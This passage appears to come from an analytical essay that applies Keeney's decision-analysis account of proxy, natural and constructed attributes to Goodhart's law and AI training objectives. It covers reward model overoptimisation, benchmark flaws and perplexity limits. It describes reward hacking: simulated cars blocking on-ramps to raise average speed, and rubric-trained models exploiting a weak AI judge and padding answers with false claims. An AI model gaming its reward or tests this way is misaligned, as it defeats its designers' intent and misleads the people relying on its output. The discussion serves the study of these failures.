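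A faulty air monitor illustrates the strong case, since it might show cleaner air than any real policy could achieve. An agency that compares ten cities will probably not encounter one, but if it searches ten thousand monitors for the lowest reading, it will mostly find broken ones. The reading is then almost unrelated to the city's actual air quality, so the agency might as well have chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same effect in their power-law example, where the expected goal eventually returns to its value without optimisation.

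A high overall correlation between the proxy and the goal gives less protection against Goodhart's law than one might expect. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Those results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy, even if the goal and the error are dependent. But in an example where large, heavy-tailed errors go with low values of the goal, optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter, so the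 effect depends on more than the thickness of the tail.

Keeney's framework has no equivalent of these results. An analyst who asks whether an attribute is direct learns that there is a gap between the proxy and the objective, but not how large that gap could become in the worst 0.1% of cases. This rarely matters when the choice is among four sites.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimises an accurate but incomplete proxy. The state of the world has L attributes, all of which a person values, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. In Keeney's terms, the proxy is more like an incomplete list of objectives, each with a good attribute of its own, than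 a proxy attribute.

They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one.

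Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. No value can go below zero, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, fully optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

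The omissions that Bond and colleagues found are therefore more serious. A forgotten objective may do no harm in an ordinary decision, but hard optimisation pushes any forgotten objective that competes for resources to its lowest possible level.

### Neth's example and the balance conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when optimizing a proxy leaves things worse than at the start. Suppose we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

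The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is 0, which lets 2^x reach 19 and x reach about 4.25. True utility is then also 4.25.

Starting from (3, 3), maximising the proxy therefore cuts true utility from 6 to about 4.25. True utility need not fall straight away, because the starting point uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources. At first x can rise to 3.58 while y stays at 3, raising true utility to 6.58, and somebody who checked the results at this stage would conclude that the proxy was working. After that, x can grow only at the expense of y, and the last 0.66 units of x require giving up all 3 units of y.

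The same process starting from (2, 2) ends in the same corner, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The proxy leads to a poor outcome that is still better than doing nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, compactness, to identify when over-optimisation is harmful. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust the available resources or take utility below that level. They proved that the condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy would push utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

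Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute may not be able to fall far enough. The example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts from (2, 2) gains, because y can't go below 0. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the proxy fails in the same way, but compactness no longer holds.

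Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the current one. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than when we started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

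Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that optimisation drives the omitted features to their minimum, the condition adds only that this would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because it turns a general worry into a question an analyst can ask a decision maker: is there anything we have now, but don't measure, that no other gain could make up for if we lost it completely?

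The same model helps in choosing between a proxy and a better attribute. The loss from using the proxy is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility that results from using the proxy. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Measuring beauty is worth doing if it would reduce utility by less than that. Keeney and Gregory's analyst faces a similar choice when deciding whether to construct a scale.

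The model's omitted features differ somewhat from Keeney's proxies, but Neth points out that the proof also covers a measure that is merely correlated with the goal. If we care only about x and optimise only y, x is the omitted feature, and it falls to its minimum if x and y compete for resources.

Neth sees a dilemma here for anyone who applies decision theory, including in cost-benefit analysis. A utility function that captures everything we value is too complex to write down, so any function we can write down is a proxy. This is a fair challenge to Keeney, whose method is to write down a utility function over a list of attributes. But Neth's results describe where optimisation ends up in the long run, and an analyst who uses the function once, to compare a few alternatives, may never optimise far enough for it to fail.

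### Complete lists with the wrong tradeoffs

A complete list of objectives would prevent the failures in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that it isn't enough. They consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about and differ only in how they trade one off against another. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, every efficient state, however bad, results from optimising some such proxy.

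In one example, an AI system that manages a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and completely sacrifice satisfaction to serve more meals.

The same can happen in Neth's example. Suppose the proxy is x + 0.05y, which includes beauty (y) but gives it a twentieth of the weight of happiness (x). At the corner where y is 0, a small increase in y would reduce x by about a nineteenth as much. The proxy would lose more from the fall in x than it gained from the rise in y, so it is still highest at the corner, where there is no beauty.

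Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Small errors in the weights can also do little harm. If the proxy here overweights happiness by a factor of two and a half, as the official in the previous section's pollution example overweighted emissions, optimising it gives a true utility of about 6.35, compared with the best possible 6.64. Keeney's practice of asking decision makers for explicit tradeoffs should catch a weight that is wrong by a factor of twenty. How much utility is lost to smaller errors depends on the shape of the feasible set, which an analyst comparing only a few alternatives may never need to know.

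## The three kinds of attribute in objectives for AI systems

During training, a reward function scores an AI system's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores higher. After training, the developers and others test the system on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Reward and benchmark scores are both attributes in Keeney's sense, but training applies much more optimisation pressure than a comparison of four plant sites.

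### Sorting the measures

Machine learning researchers often call a reward a proxy. Applying all three of Keeney's kinds to AI measures is an interpretation rather than established practice. As with tonnes of carbon monoxide, the same measure can be of different kinds for different objectives:

| Measure | Objective | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker's verdict | Prove this formal statement | Natural |
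| Proof checker's verdict | Settle the question the mathematician had in mind | Proxy |
| User's rating of an answer | Give answers that the user likes | Constructed |
| User's rating of an answer | Give correct answers | Proxy |
| Result of a test suite | Write software that works | Proxy |
| Learned reward model's score | Give answers that people prefer | Proxy |

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. This settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what its author meant. In some formal languages, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A mathematician who forgets this could prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

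Whether a rubric or human rating is a constructed attribute or a proxy depends on what the rater can see. A doctor who reads an AI system's medical advice can judge how clear it is, so a rating scale designed to measure clarity is a constructed attribute. But the doctor can't see whether the patient recovers, so a rating of the advice is only a proxy for recovery.

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs, and the program may fail on others. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and its predictions can be wrong.

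Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that in most real applications the written training objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants. They add a second problem that has no counterpart in Keeney's framework, where an analyst who chooses the site with the highest score gets that site. Even with a perfect attribute, a developer who trains for a high score gets a model that did well in training but may behave differently elsewhere. For example, a vision model might learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and then fail when an insect is on a different background.

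### Learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise against a learned reward model. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

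They then optimised language models against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn a higher reward. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence K, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of K, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

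R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and at α/β the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

If the proxy were the goal plus independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, as in the calculation in the previous section. Because it falls instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law is at work.

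They found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons in the training data, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

They derived this from a simplified model and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance. It implies that a developer should let K grow only in line with log M, because optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. It also implies that, where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

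These results partly answer Maier and colleagues, who argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. In both experiments the researchers could predict that point fairly well, but only because they had a gold score to fit their curves to. The gold score was another model's output, so the curves show how a proxy departs from that model's scores, not from people's preferences.

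### When a correlated proxy breaks down

Designers also write reward functions by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective under the behaviour they have in mind, which it calls the base policy. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did.

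In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But the cars optimised for average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

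Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gave no information about that case. The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to penalise the system for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Let r be the correlation, P the gain in proxy reward and T the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far the system's situations differ from the base policy's. They prove that

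T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, a χ² of 9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. If χ² rises to 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

The penalty worked in all four of their realistic environments, though not equally well. These are median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
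|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalised system achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. A likely reason is that the pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. Staying close to familiar behaviour can limit the damage from such an omission but doesn't supply the missing information. The results also use the best penalty strength tested. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

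### Gaming a constructed scale

A constructed attribute measures the objective directly, so it might seem safer than a proxy. Developers now often train language models on open-ended questions with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each question. An AI judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. By design, this score is a constructed attribute for answer quality.

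Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still call it a proxy, and their results support this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judge's marks. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. For instance, the judge would credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

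The other problem was the rubric itself, and a better judge did not solve it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

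The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to what an answer should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising a measure worsens whatever it omits.

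The evidence is limited because the panel consists of AI models that may share biases, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. But the same models reversed their preference without the rubric, which a bias towards it can't explain.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. A model can learn to exploit the bias, such as a preference for long answers, but not the noise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to make the target harder to learn by removing a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

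### What people say they value

Another way to find out what a rubric should contain is to ask people which attributes matter to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well people's stated priorities match what they reward. They used a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated how important seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality and safety, were to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say they value factuality more should give it more weight when they rate responses.

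Whether this happened depended on how the researchers measured factuality and the other attributes. They first used text proxies, such as the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words for "factual and informative". They also tried combinations of twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceived the responses. Finally, they used other participants' perceptions of the model that had written the response. On average, a stated priority increased the weight of the matching attribute by 0.00 with the text proxies, 0.33 with the combinations and 0.85 with other participants' perceptions.

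The fault lay largely in the text proxies, so a developer who looked only at them might wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want. But the comparison was exploratory, and the perceptions were of whole models, which people tended to see as good or bad at everything. When the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29, still well above zero.

Perceived factuality directly measures how factual an answer seems to people, but it is a proxy for whether the answer is true. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, and length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other text feature, although none of the survey questions were about length.

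### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system changes the code to solve each problem without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if the changed code passes all of them. The benchmark was a standard measure of progress for about 18 months. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark.

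Many of the flawed tests were too narrow. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution with any other name failed. Others checked for features that nobody had requested. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

The tests were too lenient in other ways. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that the systems, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

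Judged by Keeney and Gregory's five properties, SWE-bench Verified is highly operational, because a computer can easily grade it. It is not direct, because a repair can pass the tests without being fit to use. It is not comprehensive, because it gives a clean repair and a barely acceptable one the same score. A fail is ambiguous, because the program may be broken or the repair may only have used a name the tests did not expect. The headline score is less understandable than it looks, because a reader may think 80% means the system can do 80% of a programmer's repairs.

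FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would merge a code change into the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks; Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score, so the scale can separate good solutions from adequate ones.

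In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It sent only the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the rest separately. The program behaved correctly, so an ordinary test of its output would have missed the problem. But a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning, and the maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting the work.

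FrontierCode is more direct and comprehensive than SWE-bench Verified, but costs much more. Tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria to submissions, without maintainers reviewing each one, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same method for the next version. The benchmark is therefore a constructed scale that could fail in the ways Mahmoud and colleagues found. To try to prevent this, each task's author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and attempts to pass with a bad solution, which is much the same as Manheim's "pre-gaming". The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them.

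### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Suppose that governments or AI companies wanted to limit how capable AI systems may become. They would need a way to measure capability, and one candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p(i) to the i-th word of a text with N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(i)).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

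Perplexity is a natural attribute for predicting text, a proxy for capability, and a more distant proxy for danger. It is operational, because companies can calculate it without devising new tasks, and unambiguous once they agree on the text and the units. But few officials could explain what a fall in perplexity from 5 to 4 would allow a model to do, the same difficulty Baecher saw with radiation dose.

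A limit on perplexity could also lead to a causal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant identified. Perplexity may track capability well while companies are improving both. If a limit applies only to perplexity, a company has a reason to build capability in other ways, such as more reinforcement learning, and perplexity may then stop tracking capability.

This problem is most serious if perplexity is the only limit. Reaching a perplexity threshold could instead require a company to test directly what its model can do, although a company could avoid those tests if it had improved its model without reaching the threshold.

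### Treating a written reward as evidence

The remedy for misjudged proxies in decision analysis, which treats the proxy as evidence about the objective, has a close counterpart in AI. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which an AI system treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. If w is the written reward and r is a candidate for the true one, the system calculates

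P(r | w) ∝ P(w | r) × P(r).

The term P(w | r) is high if optimising w would have served r well in the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer writes the reward "maximise average speed" while imagining ordinary traffic. That reward would suit a designer who wants short commutes, but also one who cares only about speed on the motorway, so both goals remain plausible. Blocking the on-ramps would be excellent for motorway speed but disastrous for commutes, so a cautious system would avoid it or ask the designer.

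Baecher's analyst uses medical facts to link radiation to illness, whereas this system has to infer what a person meant. It can do so only if the true objective is among the candidates it considers. If none of them includes the political damage from a lockdown, the system cannot infer that the person cares about it. A cautious system may also reject a new strategy that the designer would have welcomed.

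Laidlaw and colleagues cite later proposals that also infer the true reward from the setting or from human feedback. Their own penalty relies on a similar assumption, that the written reward was reasonable for the behaviour its designer imagined. It doesn't require a list of candidate objectives, but it also provides no information about which objective is right.

Feedback could supply some of that information, depending on its form. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while their relative priorities among the seven broad attributes did not predict this lower weight. But adding such feedback improved predictions of which response a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people in general prefer, with no personal information, improved them by 1.11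 points.
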